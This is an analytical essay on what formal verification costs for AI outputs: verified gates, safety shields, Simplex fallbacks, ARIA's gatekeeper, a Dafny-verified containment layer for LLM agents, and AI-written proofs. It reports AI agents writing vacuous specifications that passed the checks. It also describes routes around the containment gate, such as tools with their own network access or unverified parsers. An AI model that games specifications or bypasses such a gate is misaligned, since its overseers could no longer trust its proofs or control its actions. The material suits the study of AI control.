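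The break-even formula gives the same result. If AI systems cut C and F by the same factor, the number of uses needed to break even does not change. Cheap search can make it affordable to prove every output, but it doesn't remove the advantage of proving something once and using it many times.

A proof may also replace something more expensive. *AI with Authority* describes a project in which one person could direct 2,087 saved changes in 37 days because nobody had to review the proofs, and it reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. The paper limits its claim to work that AI systems generate quickly, cheaply and with errors. A $100 proof may cost the operator nothing extra if it replaces an hour of an engineer's time, but it adds the full $100 if the operator would otherwise have released the output unread.

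### Does every output need its own proof?

An operator could require proofs only where a mistake would do serious harm. If one output in a hundred carries that risk, the average proof cost falls from $100 to $1 per output. This approach needs a filter to identify the dangerous outputs, and any that the filter misses would go unproven.

Reusable parts would reduce the work on the outputs that remain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes libraries of vetted software modules, in response to the high cost of projects like seL4 and CompCert. Engineers would verify the contracts of selected modules, meaning what each one guarantees to the code that uses it, instead of whole applications. If an AI system assembled a script from these modules, only the code joining them would need a new proof. That code would be new each time, so some proof search would remain, and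 the amount would depend on how often the library already has what the customer wants.

Operators can also change method as an output becomes more popular. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent built two versions of each of several compiler optimisations. One version had a single proof covering every program it compiles, and the other used credible compilation, in which the compiler produces a new proof for each program it translates. The paper recommends credible compilation while developers are still changing an optimisation, and a single general proof once they have settled on what it should do. The same could apply to AI-written code such as the weekly report script. A general proof may not be worthwhile in the script's first week, but a customer who has paid for one has a good reason to keep using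 the same code instead of requesting new code each week.

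## The view that the gate can be proved once for all outputs

Proofs about AI outputs must be repeated for each new output, but a single proof about a gate that every output must pass through can cover them all. It can even cover the outputs of AI systems that nobody has built yet, so engineers can replace the AI system behind the gate as often as they like without a new proof.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. In his example, engineers can prove that a slow sorting program, BubbleSort, is correct, but cannot do the same for a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program handle the list only through a verified component, which allows it to move items but not to add, delete or alter any. That component then checks the order in one pass through the finished list. If the list is out of order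 or late, BubbleSort sorts it instead. Sha calls this system "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", and he counts a person sorting by hand as one such component.

In the cost formula for a gate, G/N + c, G covers the proofs of BubbleSort and the checking component, and c mostly covers the check. Checking a list of a million items takes 999,999 comparisons.

### How a safety shield works

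Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward, and the agent may do dangerous things both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a component called a shield. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replace the agent's chosen action only when that action is unsafe.

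Their simplest example is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, the controller sets a valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and people draw off anything from 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Engineers build the shield before training starts:

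1. They write the safety requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time. G(level < 100), for instance, means that the level is always below 100 litres. An algorithm translates the requirements into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that enters an error state as soon as the controller breaks a requirement.
2. They describe the environment in another automaton, which covers only what matters for safety. Here that means the possible flows of water and not the energy use. This model may be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real tank can do.
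3. The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. In each turn, one player picks what the tank does, within the limits of the model, and the other picks "open" or "close". The player who controls the valve loses if play ever reaches the error state. The tank game has 602 states.
4. The algorithm computes the winning region, which contains every state from which the valve player can avoid losing for ever, whatever the tank does. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in this region.

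The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and 6 litres could flow in if nobody drew any off. A check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never allows a violation as long as the real environment stays within the model. They also prove that it forbids an action only if a violation could follow under the model. Neither proof depends on what the agent has learned. On a desktop computer, the algorithm took at most 2 seconds to build each of the shields for the tank, a simulated car and two robots in grid worlds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Operators usually have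 to leave a shield running after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices are always corrected has little reason to stop making them.

The times are short partly because the models are small. The game can have as many states as the product of the two automata's state counts, so requirements with 1,000 states and an environment model with a million could produce a game with a billion. The agent's size does not affect this number, which is a large advantage when the agent is a neural network.

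The guarantee also holds only while the tank behaves as the model allows. If the tank does something the model excludes, that counts as a win for the valve player in the game, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

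### How a verified fallback controller works

A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a single command to an aircraft is the right one. Sha proposes checking whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out. This is the principle of the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe. A decision module, also proved, determines which of the two controls the system at each moment.

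*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2020 paper that extends the design to groups of robots, explains the switching rule. Engineers work out the set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system within its limits for ever. They then shrink this set by the distance the system could move between two checks, and the decision module switches to the baseline controller when the system leaves the smaller set. For example, a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the module must switch when the car is about 42 metres from the wall.

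The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, in which the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Trust in the fallback can also rest on experience instead of proof. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller of its own and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

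*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that engineers devised Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update control systems while they were running. Its supporters now want the same freedom for AI. But proving the baseline controller can be difficult, and for many nonlinear systems there is no direct method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore leave both controllers unproved. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence of commands that should end somewhere safe, such as a drone's nearest emergency landing place. The decision module simulates the sequence, or calculates every state it could lead to, and stores the sequence if all the states are safe. If the check fails or takes too long, the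 system continues with the last sequence that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that such a system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. In simulations of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, even though their neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. This design lowers G, because there is less to prove in advance, and raises c, because each command needs its own small verification.

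A decision module that rejects every new sequence also satisfies the safety theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee usefulness. Another theorem in the paper guarantees that the advanced controller always stays in charge if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are optimal. Real components will often not meet these conditions. The design also needs a safe state to return to. An AI agent that works on files can usually refuse an action, but the controller of a power grid cannot stop and wait.

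### The gatekeeper in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to build something similar for advanced AI. Dalrymple (2024) called it a gatekeeper in the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. AI systems would help experts build a world model and a safety specification, search for proofs that an AI controller meets the specification, and train the controller into a form that is easier to verify. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup with stronger guarantees would take over, much as in Simplex. Dalrymple suggested shielding as one technique.

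This gatekeeper would require more proving than a one-time proof but less than a proof for every output. One proof would cover everything that a specialised controller did for a limited period in one application. Unlike a shield's guarantee, a proof about the controller itself would no longer apply once somebody retrained it. Dalrymple also allowed for a verifier that checks decisions as they are made, if it could run fast enough.

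In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat interface, but fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before.

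The £59 million programme now has two parts. The first, which received the £18 million and was fully funded by May 2026, is building open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people review them. The second applies such tools, starting with cybersecurity. A call that closed on 1 July 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "Blue Team" that builds and verifies security-critical software, and £2 million to £3 million to a "Red Team" that attacks the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. ARIA plans to name the successful teams in the coming months. It also accepts further Blue Team proposals on a rolling basis, and the current version of its *Safeguarded AI* gives a cut-off of 31 October 2026 and a decision date of 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027. A main controller with a monitor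 and a backup remains on Ammann's list of possible applications, but ARIA is not currently paying for a demonstration of a gatekeeper around a general AI system.

Most of the work it funds is closer to seL4, since a verified component is fixed software that is proved once. Some of these components may themselves be gates. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Every data packet on a connection must pass through its firewall. At 10,000 packets a second, a firewall that cost £3 million to build and prove would cost about a thousandth of a penny per packet in its first year.

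### A proof that covers every action an AI agent can emit

Moon and Varshney's containment work applies the idea to language-model agents. They verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework that receives an AI model's requests and carries them out. The model can request four types of action. The Dafny code represents the AI as a method with no body, so the proof covers any action the model might request.

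Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside a set workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney first prove that an abstract model of the framework follows the policy, by showing that it does so at the start and that no action can make it break the policy. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one. The seL4 team connected their specification to their code in the same way. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and the resulting program rejected the forbidden actions in Moon and Varshney's tests.

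AI agents wrote the specification, the models and the proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, on a file-reading agent and on one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through the agent's program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, a run costs $16 to $34, or at most 0.34 cents per action if the gate handles 10,000 actions. This excludes the work on the general theorem, the policy template and the process itself, which all the runs reused. PocketFlow is also an easy case because it has only four types of action, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks, with dozens of types, to future work.

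The theorem applies to a model of the gate, and whether the gate controls a real agent also depends on things outside the proof. Nobody has verified the code that turns the AI model's text into typed actions, or the Python runtime and operating system it runs on. A tool with its own network connection would bypass the gate. If an approved tool runs any command it receives, the agent could use it to delete the user's files without violating the gate's policy.

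The policy can also be empty without anyone noticing. The policy template had no field for some of the document-retrieving agent's effects. When the AI agents that wrote the proof could see the program's code, they left the nearest field blank. The rule that every recorded item must be allowed then held because no items were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, as did three extra checks that Moon and Varshney designed to catch weak specifications. Such a mistake matters more in a gate than in a proof of one output, because it affects everything that passes through the gate.

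### Which properties a gate can enforce

Suppose an operator wants an agent never to write outside one folder. Each request to write a file includes a path, which can contain shortcuts that lead elsewhere, so the gate finds the file's real location and refuses the request if it is outside the folder. This check uses only the request, the folder's name and the current layout of the file system. Engineers can therefore prove once that the gate handles every possible path correctly, and each check takes a small fraction of a second. PocketFlow's proved rule is about reading files, but a rule about writing would take the same form.

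Suppose the agent writes a program that calculates a patient's morphine dose and saves the program in the permitted folder. The gate checks the location and allows the save. The program is correct only if it gives every possible patient the right dose, as defined by a medical rule. The gate's policy covers folders, tools and step counts, so it cannot express that requirement.

Someone could add a definition of the right dose to the policy, though writing one is hard. The gate would then have to determine whether an arbitrary program meets that definition, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. It would have to search for a proof about each program or require the agent to supply one, so the work of proving would recur.

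Engineers can sometimes enforce a weaker property instead. Another of Sha's examples is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump must still be safe. Such a pump can cap the amount delivered in any four hours, whoever or whatever requests it, because this only requires adding up the recent doses. The cap could prevent a fatal overdose, but it would not stop a faulty program from giving a child an adult's dose that was under the cap, or from giving a patient too little to relieve the pain.

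The sorting example shows that gates can sometimes enforce correctness as well as limits, because checking a finished list is much easier than sorting it. The pump could likewise compare each calculated dose with a verified formula, but then the formula could calculate the dose and the AI's program would be unnecessary. A gate is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, or when the harm is an action the gate can recognise. Moon and Varshney list several such harms, including copying out a model's weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems. Even for these, the gate can enforce only what its policy can describe. It can limit the amount and recipient of a payment, but it cannot check whether the invoice was genuine.

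### What engineers must prove again after a change

| What changes | Safety shield | Simplex with a proved fallback | Containment layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if its action types stay the same |
| The safety policy | Build a new shield | Recalculate the recoverable states and re-prove the switching rule, and perhaps the fallback | Prove that the gate keeps the new policy |
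| The environment | Update the model and build a new shield | Update the model, then as for a new policy | Check that no new route to the outside world bypasses the gate |
| The gate's own code | Check that it still matches the computed shield | Re-prove the decision module | Prove again that the detailed model matches the abstract one, with extra cases for each new action type |

The row for the AI system supports the case for a gate, but the other rows bring back the maintenance term k·M. For a small shield, M may be only a few seconds of computing, but somebody first has to notice that the model is out of date. If a plumber fitted the tank with a stronger supply of up to 3 litres a second, the highest safe level for opening the valve would fall from 93 litres to 90. The old shield would still open it at 93, and the tank could need to hold 102 litres three seconds later. No error message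 would appear before the tank overflowed. Some researchers are therefore working on shields that adapt while the agent learns about its environment, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A gate that moves to different hardware may also need new proofs. Sha requires evidence that faults in the unproved component cannot corrupt the gate, and that the simple component always runs in time. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip, partly to protect them from malware in the main controller. Sha also notes that engineers often have to adapt a verified design to a new application and need to verify the adaptation too.

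For AI agents, the most frequent change will probably be a new tool. If an operator adds 50 tools a year and each requires a new $34 proof, upkeep costs $1,700 a year. If each took as much work as reply capabilities did in seL4, about one person-year, upkeep would cost nearly $7 million a year. PocketFlow's approved list appears to be a setting, so an operator can presumably add a tool to it without a new proof. The theorem would still hold, but nobody would have proved anything about what the new tool does.

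## The view that AI systems make a proof for every output affordable

A gate cannot check whether an AI-written program calculates the right morphine dose, so an operator who wants certainty about such a program has to search for a proof that it is correct. Some computer scientists accept this but think it will matter little, because AI systems will do the searching. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. By his count, seL4 took half a person-day of proof work for every line of C, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Language models can now write proof scripts with a specialist's guidance, and Kleppmann can imagine full automation within a few years, which would make verification vastly cheaper. He also expects demand for verification to rise, because he would rather have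 an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

### Why an unreliable prover is safe to use

Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, even though they make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In ordinary AI-written code, a mistake that the reviewer misses reaches the user. An unreliable prover raises a, the number of attempts, in the formula for the cost per output, (σ + a·s + c) / u, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, provided that it cannot alter the theorem or the checker.

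Better models therefore lower the cost. The proof of the file-tidying script in the first section took 20 attempts at 10 cents each and cost $3.01 in total. A model that succeeded half the time would need two attempts on average, and the total would fall to $1.21. Both totals include $1 for stating what the script must leave alone, which a better prover does not reduce. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification. He still counts that as progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks AI systems could help write specifications with a manageable risk of losing some of the meaning.

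Machine provers have improved a good deal since he wrote. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, one of the benchmarks on which language models had much more trouble producing proofs than code. Claude proved its programs correct against the benchmark's own specifications for 87.5% of the problems. On a subset of the problems, it both generated and verified a program 98.1% of the time. An operator who required proofs would still have rejected one program in eight in the first test, even though CLEVER's problems are short exercises.

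AI systems can also produce larger proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a team of its agents proved the theorem in Lean in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $60,000. Results in mathematics may make the prospects for software look better than they are, though. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI systems to verify code is significantly harder, because software is messier than mathematics and somebody must first write down how each program should behave.

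### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the verification company Theorem published the largest test so far of machine-made proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

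The team avoided writing specifications from scratch by starting with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short function that takes a string of bytes and hands it to a library, for example by asking an image decoder to open it as a picture. A program called a fuzzer runs this function over and over with different bytes and reports any that make it crash. The 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that does this for open-source software. Whoever wrote the test has already decided which part of the library to call and with what settings, so most of a specification is already there. What remains is to replace "the inputs that the fuzzer tried" with "every input":

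For every byte string x that meets the stated conditions, running the compiled test on x never causes a crash.

A fuzzer cannot establish this by trying everything. There are about 10^154 different strings of just 64 bytes.

Suppose a small decoder reads the first byte of a file as a number n and then copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. A fuzzer finds a missing size check when it tries a first byte above 100. A prover treats n as an unknown between 0 and 255 and has to show that n is at most 100 whenever the program reaches the copying step. The prover can show this if the code rejects values above 100. Otherwise, it fails at the copying step, where the check is missing. The copying is a loop, so the proof also needs an invariant, for instance that after i steps the program has copied i bytes and i is no greater than n.

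Claude did this for machine code. It wrote proofs in Rocq about instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Rocq's checker confirmed that the proofs matched the specifications. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, puts the total at 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. Proving the machine code avoids that assumption, because any error the compiler introduces appears in the machine code and makes the proof fail.

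When Claude found a bug, it corrected the program and wrote a new proof for the corrected version. РБК-Украина reports hundreds of such bugs, including several that years of testing had missed. One image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes with more than 2 gigabytes of memory available. Fuzzers seldom reach such cases because they usually keep inputs small so they can try many. In another program, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. There was also a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. People who use these libraries benefit only once the maintainers adopt the corrected versions.

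Anthropic states several limits. A verified library can still have bugs, because each guarantee is limited to the property, inputs and assumptions in its theorem. So far, the method handles only programs that do one thing at a time, are statically linked (the file contains all the library code it needs) and run in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V. Most phones and servers use ARM or x86 processors, and the proofs do not cover the different machine code that compilers produce for them. Not crashing is also a modest requirement, since a decoder that always returned the wrong picture would meet it.

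In another Anthropic experiment, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule the code should obey, and 8 when it had to work out the rule itself.

Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of old proofs to make verification of critical components considerably cheaper. The length of the proofs gives a rough idea of the current cost. Each entry point needed an average of about 750,000 lines, nearly four times the length of the entire 2009 seL4 proof. At 10 tokens a line, just writing all 180 million lines would take 1.8 billion tokens and cost $18,000 at $10 per million, or $75 per entry point. Planning and failed attempts would add to that. The project in *AI with Authority,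 from Application to Silicon* used 376 output tokens for each line of Lean it added, and at that rate the proofs would cost about $677,000, or $2,800 per entry point. Jason Hickey, who ran that project, warns against applying the rate even to the rest of his own work. The true cost could also be below both estimates if a program generated many of the lines automatically.

The difference hardly matters for widely used libraries, because at a million runs per entry point, $2,800 comes to 0.28 cents a run. This makes the libraries weaker evidence about AI outputs than they appear from the headline numbers. Claude conducted 239 separate searches, which supports the claim that machines can do the searching, but every search was for fixed software that already had users and a test.

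### A proof for code that may run only once

*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a tool called PC³, which is smaller but closer to the case in dispute. Its developers wanted a language model to write programs for a user who knows no formal logic, and to prove each program safe. They begin with the functions that can do damage, such as those that open files. For each one, the tool generates a precondition, a statement that must be true whenever a program calls the function. The model then has to write its program in Dafny and prove that the precondition holds at every such call.

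The developers tried it on path traversal, a flaw that lets a file name such as "../../passwords" take a program outside its intended folder. On its first attempt, the model produced a program that provably lacked the flaw, using 3,350 tokens, or about 3 cents at $10 per million tokens. At that price, proofs for a billion single-use programs would cost $33.5 million, compared with $3.01 billion for the file-tidying scripts.

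Much of the saving comes from attaching the preconditions to the dangerous functions rather than to the individual programs, so σ is incurred only once and only the search recurs. This works for properties that one can state without knowing what the program is for. A gate could enforce the same rule about folders without any proof search, but it might refuse an access when the program has done half its work. With a proof, the user knows before running the program that it will never attempt a forbidden access. PC³ was a prototype with one case study, and programs that make many dangerous calls would presumably take more than one attempt.

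### Checking as a condition of fast work

Hickey goes beyond the claim that proofs have become affordable, writing that for fast but error-prone AI work the proof checker "is not a tax on production but the precondition for it", because the person directing the agents does not have to read their proofs.

Hickey's project used five long-running agents, all Claude models on consumer subscriptions, which shared files and a message log. Each request was meant to produce a program, a specification, a proof, a set of tests and a simplified restatement of what the agents had proved. Lean checked that the restatement followed from the full theorem. Hickey read the statements and relied on the checker to verify the proofs. Another agent confirmed each result, and an agent that used up its budget had to stop and report failure. Hickey met the agents about once a day to decide on designs. Of the changes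 to the mathematics files, 43% came during stretches of an hour or more when he gave no instructions, the longest of which lasted almost 21 hours.

All 2,087 saved changes in 37 days went into those mathematics files. They formalise known theorems about prime numbers, so the proofs are the product and not an added cost of making something else. The smaller systems project, in which the agents built a compiler, a program that runs several tasks at once, and a chip design, is a better test of the claim. It received 1,379 saved changes in seven days, but it was only partly verified. In the chip design that Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and the other 614 came from hardware code that agents wrote without such a proof.

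He metered the last 4.86 days of the project, when the agents used 28.07 million output tokens and saved 1,376 changes, and he was present for 37 hours and 21 minutes. At $10 per million, the output tokens cost 20 cents per change. His time averaged a little over a minute and a half per change, or about $1.90 at the seL4 team's rate of pay. This leaves out the tokens that the agents read, which may have cost more than those they wrote, and he spent long spells of his time watching. Even so, the figures fit his view that human attention is the scarce resource. They also suggest that a person's time remains a recurring cost even when nobody reviews proofs, and an operator with a billion outputs could not spend 90 seconds on each.

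Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and he does not claim that others would get similar results or that the effect holds for other kinds of work. Metering of usage began after the last of the main theorems, and a dollar cost per theorem can't be calculated from subscription prices. He also reports that, partway through, the project measured how much verification added to costs and recorded the ratio internally, then withdrew it the same day when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. One of three runs fell in the range of 10 to 100 times, which the project had just denied.

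After that retraction, no number supports the claim about a tax. Hickey shows that one person can direct fast work with the checker in place, but he did not run the same agents without it, so nobody knows how far they would have got with tests and spot checks. The claim is more convincing for a long mathematical argument, where each theorem rests on earlier ones and mistakes accumulate, than for a script that runs once and that nothing else depends on.

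### Letting agents rewrite proved code

The seL4 team became slower to accept changes because each one meant repairing the proof. If an agent can make the repair, a proof may instead make changes easier to accept. An agent could try many risky ways of making a program faster and keep only those for which it can prove that the results stay correct. A compiler bug led to the theft of more than $50 million in 2023, and *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, argues that a proof requirement could let people use automated research on a trusted compiler.

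There are signs of this in practice. Slides from the Lean proof assistant project (Lean, 2026) describe SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which engineers are rewriting in Rust. They keep adding optimisations for particular processors, and the proofs adapt to the rewritten code. The slides also describe SampCert, a verified program that generates random noise to protect people's privacy in published statistics. For one common type of noise, it runs more than twice as fast as the library diffprivlib, so verified code need not be slow.

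Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has drawn attention to a compression library, lean-zip. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct without human help, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

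Compression shows how such a theorem leaves room for large changes. The compressor shortens a file by replacing repeated text with references, so that the second word of "banana banana" becomes an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. A more thorough search finds more repeats but takes longer. The decompressor follows the references however the compressor found them. An agent could therefore replace the whole search method and, in principle, would mainly have to prove that each new reference points to matching text. The agent would have to measure speed and file size separately, because a compressor that made no file smaller could satisfy the theorem.

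This benefit goes mostly to software that people keep, because it lowers M, the cost of proving a program again after a change.

### The bug beneath lean-zip

The blogger behind kirancodes.me then had Claude look for flaws in lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent would not give up because it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program almost 106 million times over about 19 hours. They found no memory error in the verified code, but they did find two bugs elsewhere.

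One bug was in lean-zip's own archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the reader used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, but the program reads in as many as the file contains. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this overflow. Attackers use this sort of error to take control of machines. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

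Neither bug contradicts a theorem, because the proofs cover only compression and decompression as Lean defines them, not the archive reader or the runtime. The runtime bug did not cause Lean's kernel to accept a false proof, but it shows that a program described as "verified from end to end" can still depend on unverified code. A million AI outputs, each with its own valid proof, would all share the flaw if they ran on the same runtime, and more proofs of the same kind would not help. A single repair would fix all of them, so the runtime is a good candidate for a one-time proof.

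A proof about machine code, like those from Anthropic and Theorem, would have had to cover the runtime, since a statically linked program contains it. That would make the trusted base smaller but the proof longer.

### Who has money at stake

Many of those who say that proof is becoming cheap sell something that depends on it. Anthropic charges for the tokens that Claude uses to write proofs. Jason Gross, who co-wrote Anthropic's post, is a co-founder of Theorem, and VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* reports that the company has raised $6 million on the claim that it can cut years of verification work to weeks or days. Metz names three more startups in the field, &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence. Verification is also Galois' business, and its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of it. Hickey had no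 outside funding, but he wrote his paper in collaboration with Claude.

These interests affect some kinds of evidence more than others. Anyone with the files can run the checker, and a company's interests cannot make it accept a bad proof. But outsiders depend on the company to disclose its costs, its failed attempts and how it chose which programs to try, and the case for affordable proofs rests on that information.

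In *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, Nethermind argues that for most software, proving a system correct does not cost less than living with the uncertainty. Blockchain code is one of the exceptions, because it is public and a single error can let a thief take millions of dollars. Nethermind builds machine-checked proofs for blockchain systems and admits that it has a stake in the question.

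## Whether checking is cheap when each output carries its own evidence

The case for AI-written proofs depends on a checker being able to accept or reject each one at almost no cost. In the file-tidying example, the final check cost one cent of the $3.01 total. For decades, engineers have run compilers, solvers and cloud services that check individual outputs, and a check has taken anywhere from a fraction of a second to seven years of processor time. The time depends mostly on how much work the evidence leaves to the checker.

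### Checking each compilation instead of the compiler

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed a way to trust a compiler's output without proving the compiler correct. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued that a proved compiler tends to stay frozen, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. Their method instead checks each compilation. An analyser compares the source program with the compiled one. If they match, it writes a proof script for a small separate checker to confirm; otherwise it produces a counterexample. Changing the compiler then requires no new proof, but every compilation requires a check.

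The compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that react to streams of input, into C programs that always had the same structure. One function ran repeatedly, and at a known line near its end, the C variables held the same values as the SIGNAL variables. The analyser therefore knew in advance where to compare the two programs.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) tested the method on gcc, the GNU C compiler, whose developers had not designed it for validation. One step it checked was register allocation, in which the compiler assigns values to registers, the small number of storage slots where a processor does arithmetic. The compiler must never overwrite a value that the program still needs. Finding a good assignment for hundreds of values is a hard search problem, but a validator only has to check the assignment the compiler made.

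Suppose a function computes t = a + b, then u = t × c, and returns u + a. At the start, a is in register 1, b in register 2 and c in register 3. A correct allocator can put t in register 2, because the function no longer needs b. A faulty one puts t in register 1 and so destroys a, which the last step needs. The validator runs the source and the compiled code side by side, using symbols instead of numbers:

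- The source returns (a + b) × c + a.
- The correct version returns (a + b) × c + a, so the validator accepts it.
- The faulty version returns (a + b) × c + (a + b), so the validator rejects it.

With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the right answer is 22 and the faulty code returns 25. A test with b = 0 would miss the error, because both versions then return the same number.

If there are too few registers, the compiler keeps some values in memory, and Necula's validator treats each of those memory slots as another variable. The validator cannot follow every round of a loop, so it uses a simulation relation, a list of matching points in the two programs with the equalities that must hold there. In Necula's example, a loop fills an array with the values g × i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The compiler removes the multiplication by keeping the current value in a register and adding g in each round.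 Under the relation, the register must equal g × i + 3. When i goes up by one, both g × i + 3 and the register go up by g, so the equality holds in every round.

Necula tested the validator while gcc compiled its own source code, about four million instructions in 5,909 functions. Checking a pass, one stage of the compiler's work, took about four times as long as the pass itself. Still, the validator needed only 9.9 minutes to check register allocation for the whole program on a 400 MHz computer, or a tenth of a second per function. That time excludes writing gcc's intermediate code to files and reading it back, which roughly doubled the total.

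False alarms were a bigger problem. Necula had chosen not to modify gcc, so the validator had to infer the simulation relation from the code before and after each pass. For register allocation, it failed to prove about 0.1% of the conditions it generated. A typical pass has roughly 1.6 million conditions, so that leaves about 1,600 failures for a person to look into. The rate was 3.5% for the pass that stops a program from computing the same expression twice, and with some optimisations about one function in ten raised a false alarm. Necula thought that compilers should ideally report what they had changed, so that validators would not have to infer it.

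### Proving the validator once

Necula's validator was itself 10,500 lines of unproved code, about as long as a typical gcc pass, and a bug in it could let a wrong compilation through. Pnueli and colleagues reduced this risk by making the final checker simple enough to verify almost by inspection. CompCert goes further. Leroy's checker for register allocation comes with a Coq proof of a theorem of this kind:

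For every source program S and every translation T, if the checker accepts S and T, then T behaves as S does.

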